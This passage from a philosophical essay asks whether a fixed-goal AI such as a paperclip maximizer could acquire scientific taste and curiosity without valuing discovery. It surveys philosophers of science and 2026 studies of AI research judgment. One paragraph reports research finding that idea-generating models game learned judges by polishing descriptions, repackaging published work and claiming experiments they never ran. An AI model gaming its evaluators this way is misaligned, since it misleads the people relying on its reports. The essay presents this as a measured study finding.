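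He also described two ways of measuring a curve. Someone who cares only about immediate use measures the points she needs, which bunch together. A scientist who wants the whole curve measures the two ends, then the middle, and so on. If the maximizer tests only the wire thickness it uses today, it will know little about the thinner wire it might want next year.

Poincaré thought that mathematicians are guided by a feeling for beauty. Anyone can combine known ideas in new ways, but nearly all the combinations are worthless. He recalled that he had left his work on a class of functions to go on a geological excursion when, stepping onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He supposed that the mind forms many combinations unconsciously, and that only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of elegance reach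 awareness. He called this sense a delicate sieve and said that a person without it would never be a real creator. He thought its rules were too fine to state, and he could not imagine a machine applying them.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1958) gave emotion a still larger role. *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* discusses Kepler's announcement of his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. Kepler wrote that he would indulge his "sacred fury". Polanyi thought Kepler was not only reporting his mood but also claiming that the facts he had found were of immense scientific interest, a claim that can be right or wrong. In Polanyi's view, only a tiny fraction of knowable facts interest scientists, who pick them out through passion, guided by a sense of beauty that nobody can define dispassionately. Without passion, inquiry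 would "spread out into a desert of trivialities".

If they are right, an AI with no feeling for elegance could not get past trivial problems. But Poincaré's explanation of why a sense of beauty picks out useful combinations weakens his case. He held that the useful combinations are precisely the most beautiful ones, because a well-ordered whole is easy to grasp and also lets us foresee a law. He measured a fact's importance by how much thought it saves us. A mind that felt no attraction to beauty could still want facts that save thought, and treat elegance as a sign of them.

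This reply is harder to make to Polanyi, because he does not treat scientific interest as a sign of something else. Yet his evidence that Kepler was right is that later scientists agreed, and a good forecast of which facts would prove important could have passed the same test. Polanyi could answer that those scientists judged with the same passion as Kepler. In that case, some facts may be of great scientific interest without affecting what anyone can predict or build. A fixed-goal AI might miss those facts, but this would not make it less powerful.

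### Whether a fixed goal is an interest

According to Brown, the philosopher Philip Kitcher compares science to map-making in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). A subway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, which suits a passenger but not a hiker, and no atlas could serve every purpose. For Kitcher, science likewise aims at significant truths, and which truths are significant depends on a particular group's practical interests and history, not on the facts themselves.

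Kitcher considered several aims that might make significance objective, such as finding the laws of nature or the fundamental causal processes. He asked why achieving each one would be valuable and found no answer that held for everyone. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, rejects the proposal that a truth is significant if it helps us discover further truths, because a truth does not become important by helping us catalogue trivia.

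Kitcher pictures significance as a graph in which questions get their importance from other questions. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before anyone had identified the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the answer might point to the cause, and knowing the cause might lead to a treatment. Once scientists had found the bacterium, the question about climate lost its importance, although its answer was still true. Not every question can get its importance from another, and Kitcher names two starting points, practical goals and natural curiosity. A child can be fascinated by the jaws of a Tyrannosaurus, for example, without thinking about how fossils are used in mineral exploration.

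A fixed goal would count as a practical goal in Kitcher's account. Magnus mentions research on raising the yield of nuclear warheads, which matters only because somebody wants the warheads. Wanting paperclips could make research significant in the same way. Kitcher has human communities in mind, but nothing in the graph depends on who the inquirers are. A paperclip maximizer's graph would have a single starting point, the number of paperclips, and every other question would matter because of its connection to that goal. The graph could still extend a long way, since making stronger wire requires knowing how cracks spread, which leads to questions about how crystals deform and then how atoms bond.

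None of the maximizer's research would start from curiosity. Magnus calls the view that all significance derives from practical ends a crude pragmatism, and he thinks Kitcher avoids it by appealing to natural curiosity. The maximizer would be a crude pragmatist, but Kitcher could not say that it had overlooked what really matters, because on his account nothing is significant apart from somebody's interests. Kitcher notes that we think people pathological if they obsess about trifles or take no interest in anything, but this is a standard that people apply to one another.

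Brown thinks curiosity is too weak to account for the significance of science. He doubts that every question at the edge of research matters only because it is useful or because it bears on a few broad questions that people naturally wonder about. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he looks for that significance in the problems that arise from concrete situations. A machine doing research would meet such problems too. If a wire snaps when the best theory predicts it will hold, anyone relying on the theory has a problem, whatever the wire was for.

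So Kitcher's account gives little support to the claim that a fixed-goal AI could not choose problems. But as Magnus points out, a significance graph shows that a question matters, not how much. The maximizer might know that the odd crystals bear on its goal without knowing whether to study them for a week or a decade.

### Chance, value and cost

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means developing it, testing it and applying it to new cases. The philosopher Nyrup illustrates the difference with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons give off light only when they jump between certain orbits. The model contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Bohr did not claim that it was correct or even probable, but he argued that other physicists should test it and develop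 its general idea.

The philosopher Charles Peirce treated the question of which hypotheses are worth pursuing as a matter of economics. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he said that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", and that testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy would override every other consideration. Elsewhere he said that anyone who examined every foolish theory he could imagine would need a miracle to hit on the true one.

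The simplest version of this idea gives each project a score:

score = *p* × *V* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost. Suppose the maximizer is choosing between two projects and measures value and cost in millions of paperclips. Project A would improve the coating on its wire. Project B would study the odd crystals, which might lead to a new material.

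| Project | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.02 | 1,000 | 5 | 15 |
| B, if its chance is lower | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |

If B has a 2% chance of success, it is five times as good as A. At 0.8% the two projects tie, and at 0.5% B isn't worth doing. The maximizer's choice therefore depends on distinguishing between very small probabilities before anyone has done the work that would reveal them. Scientists make estimates like this all the time, usually without stating a number, and they use taste to do it.

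The formula assumes that failure does no more harm than success, which is not always true. Nyrup repeats an example from the philosopher Philip Quinn about a hunter who kills half the animals she shoots at. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a wounded tiger may kill her, so she should hunt rabbits. Failure can also be useful. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that physicists expected to learn a great deal from the search for the Higgs boson whether or not they found it. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices in the ether, perhaps knotted ones. He was wrong, but his idea prompted much of the early mathematics of knots.

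Duerr and Fischer doubt that scientists can usually do this calculation numerically, since a gain in understanding and a year of somebody's labour may have no common unit. They think competent and impartial judges should weigh a theory's expected virtues instead. A theory that might connect separate phenomena could add more to our understanding, and a simple one takes fewer resources to work on. A judge can favour simple theories for this reason without believing they are more likely to be true. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer extends the approach to experiments, looking for virtues such as precision and a clear signal.

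The maximizer can measure both gains and losses in paperclips, as it could with Kuhn's criteria. But its goal doesn't determine the probabilities, or the value of a new material when no one yet knows what that material is.

### Taste as a compressed forecast

Those who think a fixed-goal AI could make these estimates say that a scientist's taste is a forecast based on experience. After seeing hundreds of ideas succeed or fail, she mostly retains a feeling that one project is exciting and another is a dead end. She may have forgotten the cases and be unable to state the rule, but she can still use the feeling to predict how a project will turn out.

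This would explain how Poincaré's sieve could be both real and mechanical. Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves contain a network that rates possible moves without looking ahead, and they spend most of their search on the moves it rates highly. Nobody wrote down the rules for a promising move, so a machine can apply standards too fine to state. But a chess program gets its result at the end of each game, while a scientist may wait years. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems have learned to judge research.

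In 1996 the philosopher James McAllister described how scientists could learn taste from experience, a process he called the aesthetic induction. Scientists give weight to a property, such as symmetry or workings that can be pictured, in proportion to how well theories with that property have succeeded empirically. When theories of one kind keep succeeding, later scientists come to find that kind beautiful. McAllister saw a similar pattern in architecture, where builders first gave iron the forms of older materials and only later admired forms that suited it. Poincaré had noticed that facts we meet often seem simple because we are used to them.

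If McAllister is right, a sense of beauty reflects which kinds of theory have worked. An AI could learn the same thing from the record of past research and might then rank projects much as a scientist with good taste would.

A forecast can also be wrong, and scientists' sense of beauty has often misled them. In 1596 Kepler proposed that the gaps between the six known planets match the five regular solids, such as the cube, nested one inside another. The planets' actual distances did not quite fit, but he was still defending the idea in 1621, two years after publishing his third law. Kepler felt the delight that Polanyi admired about both the law and the solids. In 1974 physicists proposed an elegant theory that unified three of the four fundamental forces and implied that protons decay. Within about a decade, detectors built to look for the decay had ruled out the simplest version of the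 theory. Poincaré admitted that his sudden inspirations were sometimes false, and that the false ones would nearly always have satisfied his sense of elegance if they had been true.

These cases don't show that beauty is a bad guide, because a guide that is right one time in twenty would be excellent if other methods were right one time in a thousand. But history is a poor source for estimating how often beauty is right. People remember Kepler's solids because Kepler was also right about the orbits, and they have forgotten most of the beautiful ideas that failed.

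More seriously, a forecast learned from past successes may fail in a new field, and an AI trying to outdo all of human science would often work in new fields. McAllister thought that scientific revolutions occur when a theory succeeds despite offending established taste, and quantum mechanics is one of his examples. Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1926 that Heisenberg's version of the theory had repelled him, partly because it gave him nothing to picture. His own version used waves and looked easier to picture, but the two turned out to be mathematically equivalent, and the waves do not in general move through ordinary space.

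A record of recent progress can mislead in the same way. Laudan proposed judging a theory's promise by how fast it has lately been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived strongly. Progress may have been slow because too few people were working on the theory, in which case it was weak evidence of what the theory could do. An AI that had learned to favor the theories advancing fastest would have dropped general relativity during those decades.

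Experience would not correct such mistakes quickly either. If projects like B have a 2% chance of success, a hundred of them will all fail about 13% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, they will all fail about 61% of the time. A hundred straight failures would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than five to one. In a new field, the maximizer could begin with small experiments that give results within days and improve its sense of how that field behaves, but it would learn much more slowly which fields were worth entering.

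All this counts against taste as a forecast, but it does not favour taste as a final value. Someone who loves elegant theories for their own sake has also learned from the past what to find elegant, so she gains no extra information about an unfamiliar field. But her love of elegance can keep her working on a theory when her own estimates favour stopping. Such persistence would have helped general relativity in 1940, but it also kept Kepler attached to his solids. A planner could get some of the same persistence by reserving part of its budget for projects it considers unlikely to succeed, and a scientific community may get it from researchers who compete for credit. The planner would still have only a rough forecast for deciding how much to reserve.

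### How to tell a forecast from a final value

The two views of taste predict different choices. If elegance matters only as a sign that a project will succeed, it should stop mattering once the chance of success is known from better evidence. We can add a term to the score:

score = *p* × *V* − *c* + *b* × *E*

*E* is 1 for an elegant project and 0 for a plain one, and *b* is the weight the agent puts on elegance itself. Suppose both projects cost 2 and would be worth 10 if they succeeded. Thousands of similar projects have shown that the plain one has a 0.5 chance of success and the elegant one 0.4. Without the last term, the plain project scores 3 and the elegant one 2. An agent that uses its taste only to forecast how projects will turn out has a *b* of 0 and takes the plain one. An agent that understands the figures and still takes the elegant one must have a *b* of at least 1.

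One such choice would not be conclusive, because a learned habit can outlast the evidence for it. A scientist who has long relied on elegance may keep preferring it for a while after learning that it no longer predicts anything in her field. A better test would be to give the agent time to adjust and see whether the preference fades. Another would be to change what the agent is trying to produce. A maximizer switched from paperclips to stamps should rank its projects differently, but if it valued elegant crystals for their own sake, it would still prefer them after the switch. One could also offer the agent an elegant problem whose answer nobody could ever use.

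Poincaré would probably have solved that problem. He wrote that if nature were not beautiful it would not be worth knowing. Many scientists probably use beauty to estimate *p* and also value it as an end. But a defender of the argument from science has to show that valuing beauty as an end improves those estimates, so that an agent with a *b* of zero would estimate *p* less accurately. In people it may well improve them indirectly. Somebody who loves crystals will spend thousands of hours looking at them, and those hours train her judgment. The maximizer would spend the same hours only if it expected them to serve its goal.

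## How well AI systems have learned scientific taste

If taste is a forecast based on experience, a machine should be able to learn it. The earliest attempt was to write taste down as rules. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed a program called AM (Automated Mathematician). He gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for forming new concepts and deciding which deserved attention. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how worthwhile it looked, and worked on the one with the highest score.

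Many of AM's rules concerned what makes a concept interesting. One rule was to loosen any concept with hardly any examples. Few of the lists AM compared were equal, so it loosened equality to "has the same length", which led it to the natural numbers. Another rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM studied divisors, it picked out the numbers with very few of them, which are the primes.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's accounts did not make clear how AM got these results, because the tidy scheme of tasks and general rules did not match the details he gave of the program. They suspected that some discoveries depended on rules tailored to them, which would mean the taste was partly Lenat's. AM also slowed down once it moved beyond sets and simple arithmetic, and Lenat thought this was because it had no rules suited to its new concepts.

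Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, offered a way to give AI systems taste without writing rules for it. In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI, which chooses practice tasks for agents in simple game worlds. Earlier methods favoured the tasks at which an agent was improving fastest, but an agent can keep improving at endless trivial variations of something it can already do. OMNI also used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and agents trained this way mastered more tasks. But the researchers had filled the game worlds with obviously dull variants, and spotting those is much easier than telling a good research idea from a plausible bad one.

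### Learning from citations

Researchers now train language models on records of how scientists received each other's work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. If *c<sub>t</sub>* is the number of new citations a paper gets in year *t* after publication, its impact is the expected total over all future years:

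*I* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*c<sub>t</sub>*]

Nobody can observe this total, so the researchers used the citations each paper had received so far. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same specialty and about the same date, and their citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. The researchers then trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates, having it reason in words first and rewarding it for correct choices.

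The main test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps: the two papers differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, presumably because it mostly chose by position.

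Training raised the best judge's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model with no training on these pairs, scored 81.6%. The difference is eleven pairs in a thousand, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better than the trained judge on computer science papers. A strong general model seems to have already learned, from the text it was trained on, most of what it could learn from citation data.

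The trained judge did just as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended, scoring 83.1% on 904 pairs. Training still raised its score by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or were on closely similar topics, so it had learned more than how to recognize prestigious groups or popular topics.

### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use journals' decisions rather than citations to rate research. Citations arrive years after a scientist has to decide what to work on, and they depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. The researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited, and reduced recent articles to short pitches containing only the research question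 and its theoretical framing. The task was to identify from each pitch the tier of the journal that had published the article. The tiers were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Gong and colleagues trained small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field, each labelled with its tier. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to judge the same 120 pitches.

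| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The experts hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority vote covers only 89 of the pitches, because the rest ended in ties. The trained models' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy. The models averaged 94.6% across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, while the experts' confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy.

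The result does not show that the model has better taste than the editors, because the right answer was the tier of the journal that accepted the finished article, after other editors and reviewers had seen its methods and results. An expert who correctly judged an idea weak would have been marked wrong if a leading journal had published it. Gong and colleagues call publication tier a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a measure of merit, and warn that their models may have inherited a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches. Still, the model found a pattern in the pitches that the editors could not reproduce when they judged them one by one, even though editors' decisions help to create that pattern.

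Another of their experiments bears on Poincaré's remark that the rules of taste are too fine to state. A model rewarded for reasoning in words to the correct tier reached 40.3%, while models trained simply to name the tier reached 55% to 59%. Spelling out reasons may interfere with a judgment that rests on many small cues. But Tong and colleagues' judges reasoned in words and improved substantially, so the difference may come from the details of the training.

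### Proposing ideas

A judge can help a system produce ideas as well as rank them. Tong and colleagues gave a second model a recent paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. Their trained judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. On 81.5% of test papers, the larger of two versions of the model did better than it had before this training. Against three strong general models, it won 54.2% of comparisons on average, up from 30.3% before training.

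Two details weaken this result. When the researchers repeated the training with an untrained judge, the model still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain did not come from what the judge had learned about citations. Also, a panel of three language models chose the winners by predicting which idea would get more citations. The panel was 84.4% accurate on real papers, but an untried idea may fail in ways that its abstract does not reveal. No scientist rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

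For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers each rate 2,000 research ideas from −2 to 2, then trained a separate model to predict each person's ratings. Given pairs of new ideas, the models identified the one their own researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each model also predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time, so the two researchers had similar tastes. A model trained on ratings from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the two researchers' preferences only 54% and 46% of the time.

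Gu and colleagues then used each prediction model to train an idea generator for its researcher. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general model, the first researcher preferred the tailored ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce results at least this high about one time in ten for the first researcher and three times in ten for the second, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

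They also found that a generator can exploit a learned judge. Without separate checks on quality, it may earn high rewards by polishing its descriptions, repackaging published work or claiming to have finished experiments it never ran. The language model whose taste they were imitating preferred the full system's ideas to those of a version without checks on novelty, feasibility and similar qualities in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the learned taste made less difference, with the full system's ideas preferred in 51 of 76.

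### Comparing proposals with what scientists did next

The largest test of AI-written research proposals had the least favorable results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents search the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, then compared these with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. The test covered six language models and more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents knew only the name and definition of their area, while others received a topic, a map of what was popular, or proposals that other agents had written.

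They described each idea by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Nearly all papers match some other paper on type of contribution, but few match on research plan, so rarer matches get more weight. Each feature's weight is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that feature. The weight is 1 if half of the papers do, and 4 if a sixteenth do. The score is the weighted fraction of the human papers' features that at least one proposal matched.

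This test has no chance level, so Zhong and colleagues compared the agents with how well the 2026 papers matched one another, which was between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. The agents reached 18% of that human level on average, and 26% for citing the same literature. With groups of up to 17 times as many proposals, scores rose only slowly and then levelled off.

The agents often identified the same problem as a human team but proposed a different solution. Some language models consist of many specialized parts, and loading parts that are not in fast memory slows them down. One human team retrained the component that selects parts so that it selected recently used parts more often. One agent proposed predicting which parts the model would need next, without changing the model. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents identify a research community's directions but rarely its concrete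 approaches.

Zhong and colleagues' figures support this less clearly than the example does, because human papers also rarely match one another's approaches. In the field of machine learning systems, other human papers matched 28.3% of the 2026 papers' problems and 4.0% of their approaches. The agents matched far fewer of both. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models tested, matched at most 1.8% of the problems and 0.2% of the approaches. The gap looked much smaller when the comparison used only broad labels for tasks and methods.

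A research proposal that matches no human paper may still be good, because it may be original. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 AI agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals averaged 38.5 overall and papers 49.5. The widest gap was in expected success, where proposals scored 50.4 and papers 70.7. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, so there was little sign that the agents had found good directions that people had missed.

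The ratings also show that a model that matches more human ideas doesn't always write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but reviewers rated its proposals almost as highly as the papers. The comparison with papers puts the agents at a disadvantage, because teams usually don't write up ideas that fail, while the agents' failures stayed in the sample. Five of the six models were also the smaller versions in their makers' ranges.

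### Choosing the next step

Most judgments of taste are smaller than choosing a project, such as deciding what to do next when an experiment gives a strange result. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which includes a comparison of such choices. The post divides the work of building an AI model into engineering and research, where research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. According to *anthropic recursive self improvement*, an unofficial summary of the post, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, asked its Claude models for the next step, and had a judge compare each answer with what the researcher did.

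The judge preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to the researcher's 51% of the time. Two later models reached 55% and 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64%. Equal skill would give 50% on a fair sample, but this sample contained only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a model with average judgment could have won most of them. The improvement between models is more informative because they all faced the same cases. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it amounts to about 17 of the 129 cases. Anthropic was also reporting on its own models. In another experiment in the summary, Claude agents far outdid two researchers on a research problem, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

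### Why the results differ

Judging pairs is much easier than proposing an idea worth choosing. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has a hundred ideas for a new wire, one of them excellent, and a judge that prefers the excellent idea to any given poor one 83% of the time. On average, about 17 of the 99 poor ideas will still beat it, so the maximizer would have to test those first. This is far better than testing the ideas in random order, but the judge can't help if nobody has proposed the excellent idea.

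Among judging tasks, comparing two ideas is easier than rating one. In Gong and colleagues' management test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right tier for 38.8% of pitches, not far above guessing. When shown two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, it was right 77.3% of the time. A planner deciding how much to spend needs more than a ranking, because calculating *p* × *V* − *c* requires an estimate for each project.

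The pairs also vary in difficulty. Tong and colleagues tested their judges on papers with very different citation counts. TastyBench, a December 2025 benchmark that Gu and colleagues cite, asked models to rank 38 papers from one narrow specialty by how fast they gathered citations. All the papers already had at least 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly when they saw only each paper's core idea. TastyBench has no human scores for comparison, so the poor results may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the models' taste.

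The studies also use different standards of success, and each can reward something other than good science. A paper may be cited often because its topic is fashionable. Training on citations raised the accuracy of Tong and colleagues' best judge at predicting which of two papers would get more attention online from 78.1% to 86.3%, which would fit with it having learned what becomes popular. But its agreement with conference reviewers' scores also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%, so it probably learned something about quality too. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss work whose importance emerges late.

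IdeaTaste has a similar bias, because it measures agreement with what a community did next, and communities follow fashions. So a model can score high on citations and low on matching. Like many human critics, it may recognize the kind of paper that people will admire without being able to write the particular proposals they would have written.

### A skill learned from human verdicts

These results count against the version of the argument from science that says an AI must value discoveries for their own sake to have scientific taste. Tong and colleagues' judge and Gong and colleagues' models learned to predict scientific opinion from examples, without written rules of taste. Nothing in the method required them to value discoveries. A fixed-goal AI built to make paperclips could use such predictions as evidence about which research projects would lead to more paperclips. None of the studies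 tested whether a model valued good ideas as an end, but the fixed-goal AI only needs the predictions to be accurate.

A defender of the argument could reply that the machine learned its taste from people, who supplied the citations, journal decisions and ratings. Many of them were curious about their subjects. If curiosity shaped their judgments, the studies show that a machine can copy those judgments, but not that it could have reached them alone. The reply does little to support the argument's conclusion in fields where such records already exist, because an AI trying to overpower humanity could read them. It matters more in fields that no human has explored.

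The evidence on transfer between fields is mixed. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy in physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training included physics. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, a source absent from the training pairs, their best judge improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs. Gong and colleagues' management models averaged between 32% and 38% in the other seven social sciences, compared with 55% to 59% in management. The larger models transferred better.

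Standards also change within a field. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same kind of model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The older model rated too many pitches as exceptional because leading journals had since become harder to get into.

Even these tests involve long-established fields, whose literature the general models had probably read before the extra training. None of them matches the situation the maximizer would face if its odd crystals belonged to a science that nobody had started. It would have no citations or editors' decisions to learn from, and a judge trained on metallurgy might favour whatever looked most like metallurgy.

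Experimental results could replace human verdicts, because whether a wire breaks doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the idea behind it. Gong and colleagues mention BrainGPT, a language model that other researchers trained further on the neuroscience literature and that predicted experimental results better than neuroscientists did. Such predictions help estimate a project's chance of success but are of little use for judging its value. To improve its estimate, an agent has to decide how many resources to put into further investigation.

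## Curiosity and the value of information

People often investigate something because they are curious about it, without estimating what the answer will be worth. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes three things that he thinks the word "curiosity" conflates. The first is curious behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until one can explain it. The second is the drive evolution gave us to behave this way. The third is the pleasure in finding things out, which people value whether or not it is useful.

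Soares accepts that an AI would need curious behaviour to achieve anything difficult, but he denies that it would therefore need a drive to be curious or come to value knowledge for its own sake. He compares curiosity with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it on the way, so it has reason to reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks, even if it does not fear death.

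Discovery requires curious behaviour, which a fixed-goal AI is capable of. Such an AI lacks only curiosity for its own sake, unless its goal is knowledge. The argument from science therefore needs a reason to think that the AI would investigate too little or investigate the wrong things.

### Inquiry as an end in itself

The philosopher Jane Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, argues that inquiring is valuable in itself, apart from the knowledge it brings. She uses "curiosity" for the state anyone is in when a question arises for them, so in her sense a paperclip maximizer wondering why its wire broke is curious too. Her argument starts from an imaginary man called Chip, whose implant detects every question he thinks of and a moment later makes him know the answer. The implant is never wrong. When Chip wakes in a hotel and wonders where he is, he doesn't look around, because he already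 knows. He never reads a map, works out a problem or asks a friend how she has been.

Chip can know far more than any of us, but Friedman thinks his life is worse than ours. If inquiry were valuable only for the knowledge it produces, Chip would have lost nothing by giving it up. Friedman compares him to a zombie whose store of knowledge grows while hardly anything happens in his mind.

Her other character, Bud, gets the same perfect answers from a device he wears, but he has to say each question aloud and listen to the reply. Friedman counts this as inquiry, but only barely, and she thinks Bud is hardly better off than Chip. He never finds things out by looking at the world, asking other people about their lives, or thinking something through himself. She concludes that only some ways of inquiring make a life go better.

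Those ways are often inefficient. Friedman imagines a game show that pays a million dollars for the number of jellybeans in a vat. You could count them, but the man who filled the vat is there and will tell you the truth, so you should ask him. Someone who only wants the answer should take the quickest reliable route to it, and Bud always does.

Chip's life might seem bad because he has lost other things besides inquiry. Friedman says that his friendships would suffer, and that he might miss the kind of understanding that comes only from reasoning something through. Her crossword example is more persuasive, because almost nobody wants to know the answers to a crossword. People who enjoy crosswords want to work the answers out, and Chip could only copy them in.

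But even if Friedman is right about what is good for people, Chip's case does not support the argument from science. He has given up the activity she values, yet he would beat any scientist at answering the questions that occur to him. A paperclip maximizer would accept his implant at once. Friedman points out that people pick up new questions by looking around, so the maximizer might worry that fewer would occur to it afterwards, but it could ask the implant which questions it should ask. A real agent has no such implant and has to decide which answers are worth the effort of finding.

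### Why evidence helps with any goal

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

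Suppose the paperclip maximizer has enough metal for one batch. A known process will make 100 paperclips. A new alloy will make 300 with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, so its expected output is 60. If the maximizer has to choose now, it uses the known process.

Now suppose it can first run a perfect test of the alloy. With probability 0.2 it learns the alloy works and makes 300 paperclips. Otherwise it uses the known process and makes 100. Its expected output is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140, so the test is worth up to 40 paperclips.

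Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one gives a positive result for 90% of good alloys and 10% of bad ones. The probability of a positive result is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The table splits each option's expected output by test result. For example, the alloy is good and the test is positive with probability 0.18, which contributes 0.18 × 300 = 54 paperclips.

| Option | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
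|---|---|---|---|
| Known process | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| New alloy | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Better option for each result | 54 | 74 | 128 |

An agent that doesn't test has to choose a single row, and the best row totals 100. Testing lets it choose the larger number in each column, which totals 128, so this test is worth 28.

Good's proof applies the same reasoning to any number of options and results. Let *a* be an act, *H<sub>i</sub>* the hypotheses the agent is considering, *E<sub>k</sub>* the possible results, and *u*(*a*, *H<sub>i</sub>*) the utility of *a* if *H<sub>i</sub>* is true.

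1. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility, which gives it
*U*<sub>now</sub> = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*H<sub>i</sub>*) *u*(*a*, *H<sub>i</sub>*)
2. An agent that looks first will pick the best act for whichever result it sees. Before looking, it expects
*U*<sub>look</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*E<sub>k</sub>*) max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*H<sub>i</sub>* | *E<sub>k</sub>*) *u*(*a*, *H<sub>i</sub>*)
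3. The probability of a result, multiplied by the probability of a hypothesis given that result, is the probability of both together. So let *f*(*a*, *k*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*H<sub>i</sub>* and *E<sub>k</sub>*) *u*(*a*, *H<sub>i</sub>*), which is the entry in the table for act *a* and result *k*. Then *U*<sub>look</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *f*(*a*, *k*).
4. Adding a row's entries gives the act's expected utility without the test, so *U*<sub>now</sub> = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*a*, *k*).
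5. Let *a*\* be the best single act. For every result *k*, the best act for that result does at least as well as *a*\*. Adding up over all the results, *U*<sub>look</sub> ≥ *U*<sub>now</sub>.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can give each state the tax rules that suit it best will do at least as well as one that must impose the same rules on every state.

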